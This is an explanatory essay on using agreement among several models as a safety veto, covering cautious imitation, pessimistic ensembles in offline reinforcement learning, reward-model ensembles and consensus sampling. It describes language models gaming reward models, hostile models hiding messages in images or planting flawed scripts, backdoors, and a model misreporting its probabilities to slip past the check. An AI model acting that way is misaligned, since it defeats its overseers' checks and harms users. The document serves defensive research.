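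Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the mentor would delete a volume and a 10% chance of keeping it, and another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it deletes the volume with probability 0.6, keeps it with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If both models gave 60% and 40%, it would never ask. The chance of asking depends on how much the models disagree, not on how hard the mentor's choice is to predict. A model that gives an action zero probability vetoes it.

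Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant request, the mentor decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and good photo opportunities. The mentor says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With three clients and four features, that makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the mentor. A client leaves if the recommendations fit some other pattern more than 100 times better than the client's own.

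Cohen and colleagues describe the imitator's position after 1,000 steps, with α at 10⁻¹⁴. It was still allowing vetoes by models with less than one chance in ten trillion of being right. For one client, models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444 to the combination of no vegetarian options, a star, no local dishes and good photos. The imitator therefore chose that combination with a probability of 0.111, although by far the most probable model gave it 0.222. The lowest probabilities for all 16 combinations, calculated from the models' listed probabilities, add up to about 0.37, so the imitator would have handled that client's request itself about 37% of the time and asked about 63% of the time.

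Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, and no client ever left. It asked on 1.5% of all steps, or roughly 4% of the about 12,300 steps that had a request to handle. The example was easy because the true model was in the collection and the models could be compared exactly.

The general limit on questions is much weaker. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

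|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the starting probability of the true model of the mentor. Because this sum is finite, the chance of asking can't stay above any fixed level forever. But the total number of questions can still grow without end. If the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

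For the travel agency, with 17 actions and equal starting probabilities for all the models, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be informative about a run of 32,768 steps. The 487 questions asked in the experiment are much better evidence that the method can work with few questions. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

A smaller α makes the imitator safer. The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and in the travel agency the chance that it ever drops out is at most about one in 190 million. But making α ten times smaller raises the limit on the number of questions a thousandfold. Choosing α also requires estimating w, and Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance for doing so.

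While the true model is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. Asking the mentor can add at most the mentor's probability again, so at any step each action is at most twice as likely as if the mentor were acting alone. Over many steps these increases can multiply. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that are very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator. But the bound tightens so slowly as events become less likely under the mentor that, with the travel agency's settings, it would be useful only for events that are practically impossible anyway.

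That result also assumes that the world responds the same way whoever chooses the action. A client who is ruder to a program than to a person would break this assumption. The need for the true model is harder to avoid, and Cohen and colleagues admit that any computer model of a person will be wrong to some extent.

### When real models trigger the question

Simpler versions of the idea work without a complete collection of models. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 in which an imitator became more robust by deferring to its demonstrator when several trained copies disagreed enough. In later experiments, an imitator that kept asking until its estimated error fell well below the level that first made it ask needed more answers in total but interrupted people less often.

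Language models can all be wrong together, a possibility the theory rules out by assuming that one of the models is true. A system that answered only when Kohli's nine models agreed would have left more than two-thirds of the cases unanswered and still been wrong on some of the rest.

Disagreement is more useful when advisors choose among many possible answers than when they vote yes or no. If two advisors wrongly approve the same deletion, their votes are identical. But when two of the models Kim and colleagues compared both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose different wrong answers, so a system that asked for help whenever they differed would have caught many of those errors. It may therefore be better to ask each advisor what it would do with a volume, or what it thinks the volume contains, than to ask only whether it approves the deletion.

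Asking one model the same question several times is a cheaper way to look for disagreement, but it misses mistakes the model makes consistently, such as GPT-4.1's repeated errors on science questions.

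## How well does trusting the lowest estimate work in reinforcement learning?

The agents in the last section ask a mentor when their models disagree. An agent that learns from old records often has no mentor to ask, so it needs another way to use disagreement. A popular method is to have several neural networks estimate how good each action is and use the lowest estimate.

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent to choose actions that earn as much total reward as possible, usually by trial and error. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records, such as a year's log of what engineers did with storage volumes and how each case turned out. This suits fields like medicine and driving, where trial and error can hurt people. Many offline methods use *value networks*, which estimate the total reward the agent can expect from taking a given action in a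 given situation.

### Why the agent overrates actions it has never seen

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions that are all worth 0, and its estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the agent will believe its best option is worth 1.54, because that is the average of the highest of ten estimates. This is the unilateralist's curse with ten options in place of ten people.

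The error then spreads, because a value network learns the value of an action as the sum of its reward and the estimated value of the best next action. If the agent faces the same kind of choice at every step and discounts future rewards by 1% per step, each step adds another 1.54, and the total overestimate approaches 154.

An agent that can act would try an action it overrates, get a disappointing reward and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't test its estimates this way. Its estimates are also least accurate for actions that rarely appear in the log, so it tends to settle on those actions.

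An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, measured how much this matters using D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that an agent acting at random gets about 0 and an expert gets 100. Across 18 tasks, an agent that imitated the log averaged 49.9, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, averaged 16.2.

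SAC did this badly even though it has some protection. It trains two value networks and learns from the lower of their estimates, a 2018 technique called *clipped double Q-learning*. The technique's inventors meant it for agents that learn by trial and error and can correct the remaining mistakes.

### The lowest estimate as a veto

Suppose three networks estimate the value of two ways to deal with an idle volume:

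| Action | In the log | Three estimates | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive it | Often | 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Delete and rebuild it | Never | 9, 7, 2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

An agent that trusts the mean estimate deletes the volume, while one that trusts the lowest estimate archives it. The networks have all learned from many examples of archiving, so their estimates for it are similar and taking the minimum lowers its value only slightly. Their estimates for deleting are only guesses and differ, so the minimum falls further below the mean.

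An action's lowest estimate is above a given bar only if every network's estimate is above it. Taking the minimum is therefore a unanimity rule for any bar, and the agent picks the action that all the networks rate above the highest bar. The agent overrates a bad action only if every network does.

The veto gets stronger as the number of networks, N, grows. If the estimates follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of them averages about

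m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) × σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An and colleagues use this approximation to show that the minimum acts as a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is about 0.6σ for 2 networks, 1.6σ for 10, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.0σ for 500.

Using the lowest of ten networks' estimates takes 0.3 off the mean estimate for a familiar action with σ = 0.2, and 4.7 off the mean for an unfamiliar one with σ = 3. With 500 networks, the reductions are 0.6 and 9.1. The unfamiliar action therefore needs a mean estimate about 4.4 higher to be chosen with ten networks, and about 8.5 higher with 500. An unfamiliar action that really is better by 6 would be chosen with ten networks but not with 500.

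### How many networks the veto needs

An and colleagues created SAC-N by adding more networks to SAC and changing nothing else. It averaged 84.5 on the 18 tasks, against 73.7 for the leading earlier method, CQL (conservative Q-learning), which directly lowers the value of actions outside the log. On one log from a half-trained hopping robot, SAC-N's score rose from 0.8 with two networks to 100.3 with 500.

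An and colleagues traced the need for five hundred networks to a lack of diversity among them. The networks give similar estimates for actions in the log. If their estimates also change in similar ways as an action moves slightly away from the logged ones, they will be similar for the new action, and the minimum will barely penalise it. The variance of the estimates after a small step of size k in direction w is about k²wᵀVw, where V measures how much the networks' slopes differ. When the slopes line up, there is always some direction in which this variance is close to zero, and the agent can move that way without triggering a veto.

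Their second method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a training term that pushes the slopes apart. It scored about the same as SAC-N, 85.2 on average, with far fewer networks:

| Simulated task | Networks in SAC-N | Networks in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Running (halfcheetah) | 10 | 10 |
| Walking (walker2d) | 20, or 100 for the expert's log | 10 |
| Hopping (hopper) | 200 to 500 | 50 |
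| Robotic hand, turning a pen | 100 | 20 |
| Robotic hand, three other tasks | 100 | 50 |

An and colleagues chose these settings, but five networks or fewer were enough for logs that recorded an agent's whole training, which contain many different actions.

Making the networks' estimates differ for every action doesn't work. When An and colleagues simply rewarded variance in the estimates, the walking robot earned at most 511 points, compared with 5,236 under EDAC. The estimates came to vary almost as much for familiar actions as for unfamiliar ones, so the variance no longer showed which actions were unfamiliar.

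### Why the networks should learn separately

SAC-N and EDAC train every network on the same target, the reward plus the networks' lowest estimate for the next step. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this common design is a mistake because it can make the final estimate optimistic. The alternative is to train each network only on its own estimates and have the agent apply pessimism when it chooses an action.

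Training every network on the same pessimistic target can raise a value estimate instead of lowering it. Suppose the networks' errors have a standard deviation of 1 in situation A and 3 in situation B. Suppose also that raising a network's value for B by 1 lowers its value for A by 0.5, because the network fits all its data together. If all the networks learn from a shared target one standard deviation below their mean, the target for B falls by 3, which raises every network's value for A by 1.5. Subtracting one standard deviation at A lowers that value by only 1, so it ends up 0.5 higher than it would have been without pessimism.

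If the networks learn separately, each one's error at B carries over into its own value for A. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation at A grows to √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8, and the pessimistic value is 1.8 below the mean. Separate learning can't turn the penalty into a bonus, because a standard deviation is never negative.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse than real ones. They then simulated 1,000 small random problems with simpler models, and the shared target produced a bonus somewhere in 221 of them.

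They also built an algorithm, MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), whose networks learn separately, and compared it with versions that share a target, which differ by only two lines of code. In the hardest tests, a four-legged robot must piece together a route through a maze from logs of other journeys. With 64 networks, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two datasets from the largest maze, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method they cite. The versions with a shared target failed completely.

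On easier tasks the results are less clear. With four networks, a shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64, the shared minimum's scores dropped significantly on 7 of 12 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' success using a shared minimum with up to 500 networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues' versions could also include a CQL-style penalty, and the two kinds of pessimism may have added up. Similarly, when An and colleagues gave CQL more networks, its score on the half-trained hopper's log fell from 61.9 with two networks to 43.7 with 100.

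Training with 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried faster designs, including one network with 64 separate output layers, which ran at 88% of the single-network speed. These designs were competitive on the easy tasks but failed at most settings in the mazes. Value networks that share most of their parts can make mostly the same mistakes, much like advisors who read the same summary.

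The cost remains a concern. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the need for a large ensemble as a weakness of SAC-N.

### Penalising or forbidding unfamiliar situations

Two methods from 2020 use networks that predict what will happen after an action instead of how good the action is. The agent then practises on these predictions. Without a safeguard, it finds plans that seem to work only because the predictions are wrong.

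*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the predictions are uncertain. Each network predicts the next situation as a bell curve, and the penalty is λ times the largest spread among these curves. If the predicted reward for deleting a volume is 5, the largest spread is 3 and λ is 1, the agent counts the reward as 2.

Yu and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty measure is never smaller than the true prediction error, the reward an agent earns in practice is at least what it earns with the penalty. The learned policy also does at least as well as any other policy minus twice the total penalty that policy would incur. But the proof can require a very large λ, the weight on the penalty. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the agent discounts the future by 1% per step, λ can be as high as 99, so a prediction error of 0.01 cancels almost all of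 the maximum reward for a step. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues use an uncertainty measure with no such guarantee and let the user choose λ.

MOPO's measure can miss disagreement between networks. If one network confidently predicts that the service will survive a deletion and another confidently predicts that it will crash, both predictions have a small spread, so the penalty is small. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only this measure, and that a 2022 study tested several others in MOPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement between networks as the typical measure in such methods.

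*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement directly as a hard veto. It trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode ends in a state with a large negative reward that the agent can never leave. A network that predicts a much better outcome than the others triggers the veto as easily as one that predicts a much worse outcome. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent similarly includes a model that predicts zero reward forever, but *MOReL* applies its penalty only where the four networks disagree.

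On the 12 D4RL tasks used to test both methods, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. MOPO scored higher on all four running tasks, though one was nearly a tie, and MOReL scored higher on all eight hopping and walking tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the dynamics of hopping and walking as chaotic, so that staying close to the logged data helps. That would favour a hard veto, although the two methods differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

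Yu and colleagues argue for a soft penalty because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground, which a hard veto forbids. They tested this by using logs of a robot learning to run to train an agent to make it jump. MOPO earned about 4,017 points, more than twice the best episode in the log (1,809), while the same method without a penalty earned 2,971. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots and keeps λ adjustable.

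### What too much pessimism does

The penalty can also lower scores. On a log that mixed data from an expert hopper and a weaker one, MOPO scored 23.7 and the version without a penalty scored 56.0, although the second score varied widely between runs. Simply imitating the log scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that MOPO often can't recover expert-level performance even when the data contain it.

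An and colleagues' results for EDAC show both kinds of failure. These are its scores on hopping with 50 networks, for different weights on the term that makes the networks' slopes differ:

| Source of the log | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Half-trained agent | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| That agent's whole training | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
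| Expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

With the expert's log, the agent needs strong pessimism, and more of it does no harm. The log covers only a narrow range of actions, nearly all of them good, so the agent has little to gain by straying from it. With a log of random actions, each increase in the weight on pessimism lowers the score, probably because the agent can only do well by behaving differently from the log.

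Even a well-judged veto gives up any reward that depends on behaviour missing from the log. On a hopping task, MOReL scored 3,642 points when it learned from a half-trained agent's log and 2,354 when it learned from a random agent's. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can avoid a loss of this kind.

Researchers usually find the right amount of pessimism by trying several settings. An and colleagues tried between 5 and 20 networks for most running and walking tasks and between 100 and 1,000 for hopping. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest starting with strong pessimism, adjusting the CQL-style penalty, and then checking whether less pessimism works better. In their benchmark tests, they tried 12 settings on each easier task and ran every trained agent for 100 episodes in the simulator.

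These benchmarks differ seriously from the situations offline learning is meant for, because a hospital that can't let an agent experiment on patients also can't run 12 versions of it and keep the best one. Scores for the best setting therefore show what the method can do with good tuning, and a method that works across many settings may be more useful than one with a higher best score.

### Softer rules than the minimum

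The minimum has no separate control for pessimism, because the number of networks sets the penalty. Two alternatives are to ignore the few lowest estimates, or to subtract some multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. They can lead to very different choices, as with these estimates from five networks:

| Action | Five estimates | Lowest | Second-lowest | Mean minus one standard deviation |
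|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 8, 0 | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 16 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The minimum picks C, the second-lowest estimate picks B, and the mean minus one standard deviation picks A.

Using the second-lowest of five estimates is a 4-of-5 rule, because it clears a bar only if at least four of the networks' estimates do. In general, using the j-th lowest of N estimates is an (N − j + 1)-of-N rule. The second-lowest ignores the one low estimate for B, which is right if that network is broken and harmful if it is the only sound one. With normally distributed errors, the second-lowest of five averages 0.50σ below the mean, compared with 1.16σ for the lowest.

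With a fixed quantile, the estimate also doesn't become more pessimistic as networks are added. The 10th percentile stays about 1.3σ below the mean, so a developer can add networks to measure disagreement more accurately without strengthening the veto.

Mean minus deviation separates the two choices completely, but it also penalizes an action for a high outlier. Action C scores below A because one network rates it at 16, even though no network rates it below 6. That is sensible if any disagreement means the networks are guessing. With a large enough multiple of the standard deviation, the rule can also be harsher than the minimum. MSG subtracts 4 or 8 standard deviations in most of its maze settings, while the lowest of 500 estimates is only about 3 below the mean. The standard deviations aren't directly comparable, though, because MSG's networks learn separately.

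### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem with *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. Developers train a language model to earn high scores, but the reward model makes errors. With enough training, the language model will learn to give answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Scores then keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*.

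Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether using several reward models could prevent overoptimization. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained five smaller ones on its choices. The five differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. To imitate human disagreement, they also ran tests with 25% of the choices reversed. They compared using the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

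The first test generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score. When the data contained reversed choices, the answers chosen by combined score were up to about 75% better than those chosen by a single reward model, as judged by the large model. Overoptimisation still occurred with the mean, but not with the minimum or the variance penalty.

In the second test, Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the scores. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but ended it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. The researchers like that the minimum has no setting to tune, but warn that its caution can sometimes lower performance.

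Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with real human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when one of them chose the best of many answers, reward models built from other base models scored its choices much lower than it did. Those built from the same base model gave scores closer to its own, and this difference persisted in larger models.

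Five reward models built from five base models gave better results than five built from one, and both groups beat a single reward model. Coste and colleagues built all five of their models from one base model, so they didn't test the more diverse kind of panel.

Some reward hacking survived even when each reward model had a separate base model. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. All five reward models overrated these answers, so the lowest score was too high as well. The base models differed only in their random seeds and samples of the same text collection, and the reward models learned from the same human choices, so it isn't surprising that they shared some errors.

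Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the minimum and found it worse overall than the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. They first had to make the reward models' scores comparable. A reward model trained on choices between two answers learns only which is better, so it can add any constant to all its scores for a question. If one of five models scores everything 3 points lower than the rest, it always sets the minimum and the other four have no effect. They fixed this by training the scores for each pair of answers to add up to about zero.

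Later work has tried to reduce the compute these panels need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single network with several output layers did as well as separate reward models. A review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each member a small set of extra weights resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers did. Both designs save compute by sharing one base model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that diversity among base models matters most.

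## Can several generative models veto each other's outputs?

Panels of reward models judge an answer by reading it, but some harms don't show up that way. A model might hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture (*steganography*) or leave a security hole in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that even a highly capable inspector can't reliably find some of these harms, so a reviewer wouldn't know when to veto them.

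Their method, *consensus sampling*, relies on probabilities instead. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, so multiplying the probabilities of the pieces gives the chance of it producing a given answer. People, by contrast, can't look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they were to draw exactly that cat, as Kalai (2025) points out in a talk with the same title. A picture with a hidden message is far more probable under the model that hid the message than under other models, even if it looks normal.

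### How consensus sampling works

Suppose a company has n models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each request, it does the following:

1. It picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the n models would give that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the mean of all n.
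4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains.

For example, the company wants a script that clears out old storage volumes. It has three models and sets s at 2. Models 1 and 2 are safe, while Model 3 always writes a script with a hidden flaw. The models can produce four scripts:

| Script | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of two lowest | Mean of all | Chance of acceptance |
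|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0 | 10% | 13.3% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.7% | 0 |
| C | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 26.7% | 0 |
| D (flawed) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.0001% | 33.3% | 0.0003% |

The company draws the flawed script in a third of all rounds but accepts it only three times in a million. It accepts script A in 10% of rounds and otherwise tries again. Scripts B and C are harmless, but the company always rejects them because only one model would write each. The method cannot distinguish a brilliant answer that only one model can produce from a sabotaged one.

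### Why the risk stays low

Call a model's *risk* the probability that it gives a harmful answer to a request. Consensus sampling's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof takes four steps:

1. The chance of drawing a particular answer in a round is the mean of all n probabilities. The chance of accepting it has the same mean as its denominator, so the two cancel. The chance that a round ends with that answer is therefore the mean of its s lowest probabilities.
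2. That mean can't be higher than the mean for any other group of s models, including the s safest.
3. Adding up over all harmful answers, the chance that a round ends with a harmful one is at most the average risk of the s safest models.
4. There are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that average.

Nobody has to list the harmful answers, and the other n − s models can have any probabilities. In the example, the safe models write the flawed script once in a million, so with R at 10 the company gets it at most ten times in a million.

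The guarantee also limits how much information a hostile model can leak. Kalai and colleagues show that the company could get exactly the same results by drawing R answers from the safe models and letting the hostile ones affect only which of the R, if any, comes out. That choice carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 5.7 bits when R is 50. A 20-digit number takes about 67 bits, so one answer can't leak it, but the limit applies to each request separately and doesn't rule out leaking the number over a dozen answers.

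Multiplying the risk by R is acceptable only if safe models almost never cause the harm. Kalai suggests that today's models might have about a 5% chance of being jailbroken, meaning tricked into breaking their rules, and ten times that is 50%, which is no protection. The same jailbreak also often works on many models. Backdoors, which make a model misbehave on a secret cue, suit the method better because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than n − s models.

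The proof also assumes that each model draws its answers from the probabilities it reports. If Model 3 always wrote the flawed script but reported a one-in-a-million chance of writing it, all three reports would match and the company would accept the script every time it came up. The company therefore needs to run the models and draw the answers itself, which it can't do with models it reaches only through another company's service.

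### How often it abstains

Safety requires only s safe models, but getting answers also requires the safe models to agree. Kalai and colleagues measure this agreement by *overlap*. For each possible answer, they take the lowest probability that any model in a group gives it, then add up these minimums. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never give the same answer have an overlap of 0. In the example, the safe models have an overlap of 0.2, which comes from script A.

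If two of three models are safe, the hostile third has only a limited ability to force abstention. For any answer, the second-lowest of the three probabilities is at least as high as the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. The mean of the two lowest is therefore at least half of that, so each round succeeds with a probability of at least half the overlap. With an overlap of 0.2, each round has at least a 10% chance of success, and the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ.

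If s of the n models are safe and s is more than half of n, the general bound is (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ, where Δ is the largest overlap among any n − s + 1 of the safe models. With five models, four of them safe, Δ is the overlap between the two safe models that overlap most.

These are the results for a 10% chance of success per round:

| R | Chance of abstaining | Guaranteed limit on risk, as a multiple of the safe models' average | Limit given 10% success per round |
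|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50 | 9.9 |

Raising R from 10 to 50 raises the multiplier in the general guarantee from 10 to 50, but this overstates the effect. The proof of the abstention rate gives the exact multiplier, (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z, where Z is the chance that a round succeeds. It never exceeds 1/Z, which is 10 here. The company can estimate Z from the fraction of rounds that succeed.

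R does not change the mix of answers, so a smaller R makes harmful answers rarer only by making all answers rarer. If the company reruns the request after every abstention, it is in effect raising R.

Setting s to 1 gives each model a veto, since any model can block an answer by giving it zero probability. The risk is then at most R times that of the safest model, so one safe model is enough, but one hostile model can force the company to abstain almost every time. This is the usual tradeoff between safety and liveness. In the example, Model 3 would veto A, B and C, so only D could come out, about once in a million rounds. The guarantee would still hold, but a company that kept retrying until it got an answer would end up with D, the flawed script.

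### Long answers rarely overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two sources generated ordinary pictures, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each of its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s set to 2 never output one. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one try and on none when allowed four. However, both ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%.

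Separate models may overlap very little, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. They built on *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which used a similar method, comparable to setting s at 1, to stop models from copying protected works. Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each protected work went to only one of two models. An exact copy was then likely under only one of them. Their experiments found little overlap between language models, even ones trained in the same way.

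Small differences in style can cause this. Suppose an answer involves 100 independent choices between two options, such as whether to add an optional comma. If one safe model picks the first option 60% of the time and another safe model picks it 40% of the time, their overlap is 4.4%. With 400 choices, it is 0.005%. At that overlap and with R at 50, a company with one hostile model would, in the worst case, abstain on 99.9% of requests. It would need about 26,000 rounds to answer half of them. Real models may do better, because a good model tends to continue in whatever style the text already uses.

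Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) found the problem in practice in an independent test, reported in *Defense via Consensus*. They trained two copies of a language model to end every answer with a joke, and trained each copy to begin with a different word. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, because nearly every answer from one copy began with a word that the other would almost never use.

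Narang and colleagues' alternative applies the veto to each word or piece of a word. At each step, it takes the lowest probability that any model gives each possible next piece, scales these probabilities up to add to 1, and uses them to draw the next piece. Of 320 answers, 305 kept the joke and none began with either unwanted word.

The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues uses the lowest probabilities in the same way, but with the leftover probability it asks a mentor. Scaling the lowest probabilities up to sum to 1 instead weakens the guarantee at every step. If they add up to 0.95 before scaling each time, an answer of 200 pieces can be up to 28,500 times as likely as it was under the safest model. The method can still remove unwanted behaviour that appears in only one model, as it did in this experiment, but no useful worst-case limit supports that result.

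Requiring approval from fewer than all the models recovers abilities that one model lacks. When Narang and colleagues taught the joke to only three of four models, the unanimous version never produced it, while a 3-of-4 version produced it in 104 of 128 answers. But when they trained some of the models on bad medical advice, the number of harmful answers under the 3-of-4 rule rose from 1 of 80 with one such model to 13 with two and 36 with three.

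Short answers are a simpler way to get overlap. If models can only answer yes or no, those that agree also overlap. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models agreed on 85% of a set of competition maths problems and was right on 99.5% of those, but on harder science questions its unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, having large models write short hints for a small model that is unlikely to hide anything and letting the small model write the answer.

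### Can the abstentions be removed?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but saves every rejected answer. If all R rounds fail, it keeps the s answers that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities the models gave it, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

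This fallback can select the wrong answer. In the script example with R at 10, all ten rounds fail 35% of the time. By then the flawed script D has almost certainly come up. Only A had a higher chance of acceptance, so D is usually one of the two scripts the company keeps. Model 3 gives D a probability of 100%, so the company then chooses D. Overall, the company gets the flawed script about a third of the time, as often as if it had picked a model at random.

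Cui and colleagues prove that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safe models, plus (1 − Z)ᴿ times the risk of the fallback. The second term is small only if R is much larger than 1/Z, though they call it negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks exponentially as R grows. Their safety guarantee also requires at least R models. With a 10% chance of success per round, cutting the chance of using the fallback to about one in a million takes 131 rounds, and so at least 131 models. If the overlap is as small as in the 400-choice example, 50 rounds would lead to the fallback 99.9% of the time.

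The term wasn't negligible in their own experiments either. These used simulated unsafe models, whose probabilities Cui and colleagues made by altering those of real ones, and averaged over many panel sizes and values of R:

| Unsafe models | Original: from a safe model | Original: abstains | Original: from an unsafe model | Reliable: from a safe model | Reliable: from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
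| Fewer than half | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The original method abstained on more than 70% of requests, so the new one, which runs the same rounds, must have used its fallback about as often. Cui and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in safety, but their measure counts each abstention as a failure. With the new method, unsafe models answered roughly twice the share of requests. But when fewer than half the models were unsafe, a larger share of the answers it gave came from safe models, 83% compared with 72% for the original method. That result depends on how the simulated models behaved, and a model that puts all its probability on one harmful answer, like Model 3, is a much harder test. The measure also records only which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer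 was harmful.

No fallback can avoid the problem entirely. Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that always answers must give some answer at least 1/Z times as often as some group of s models would on average. That group could be the safe models, and that answer could be harmful. The original method reaches this limit exactly if it keeps trying until it accepts something. With the three script models, the flawed script then comes out ten times in a million.

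Cui and colleagues also describe a version that learns from mistakes. When someone finds that an answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using it for similar requests. In their simulations, about 90% of the models it identified were unsafe. But someone first has to notice that the answer was harmful, and hidden messages and planted security holes are designed to go unnoticed.

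A company that can't accept abstentions could fall back on a small, trusted model. The added risk would then be at most the chance of abstaining times the small model's risk, which is low if that model is too simple to hide a message or plant a flaw. Answers to the hardest requests would be worse, since the large models probably overlap least on those.

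## Do people judge differently when each of them holds a veto?

People know the rule that combines their votes and may vote differently because of it, whereas a generative model gives an answer the same probability whatever rule combines it with other models. The calculations for the deletion panel assume that its advisors' error rates stay the same whether the company needs one approval or three. Most of the research on whether people change their votes in response to the rule concerns juries, where convicting is the risky action and a single vote to acquit can block it.

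### Why a juror might vote against their own judgement

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring unanimity can change how jurors vote so much that it stops protecting the innocent. Their argument depends on *strategic voting*, or voting for whatever would bring about the best result, even if it differs from one's own opinion.

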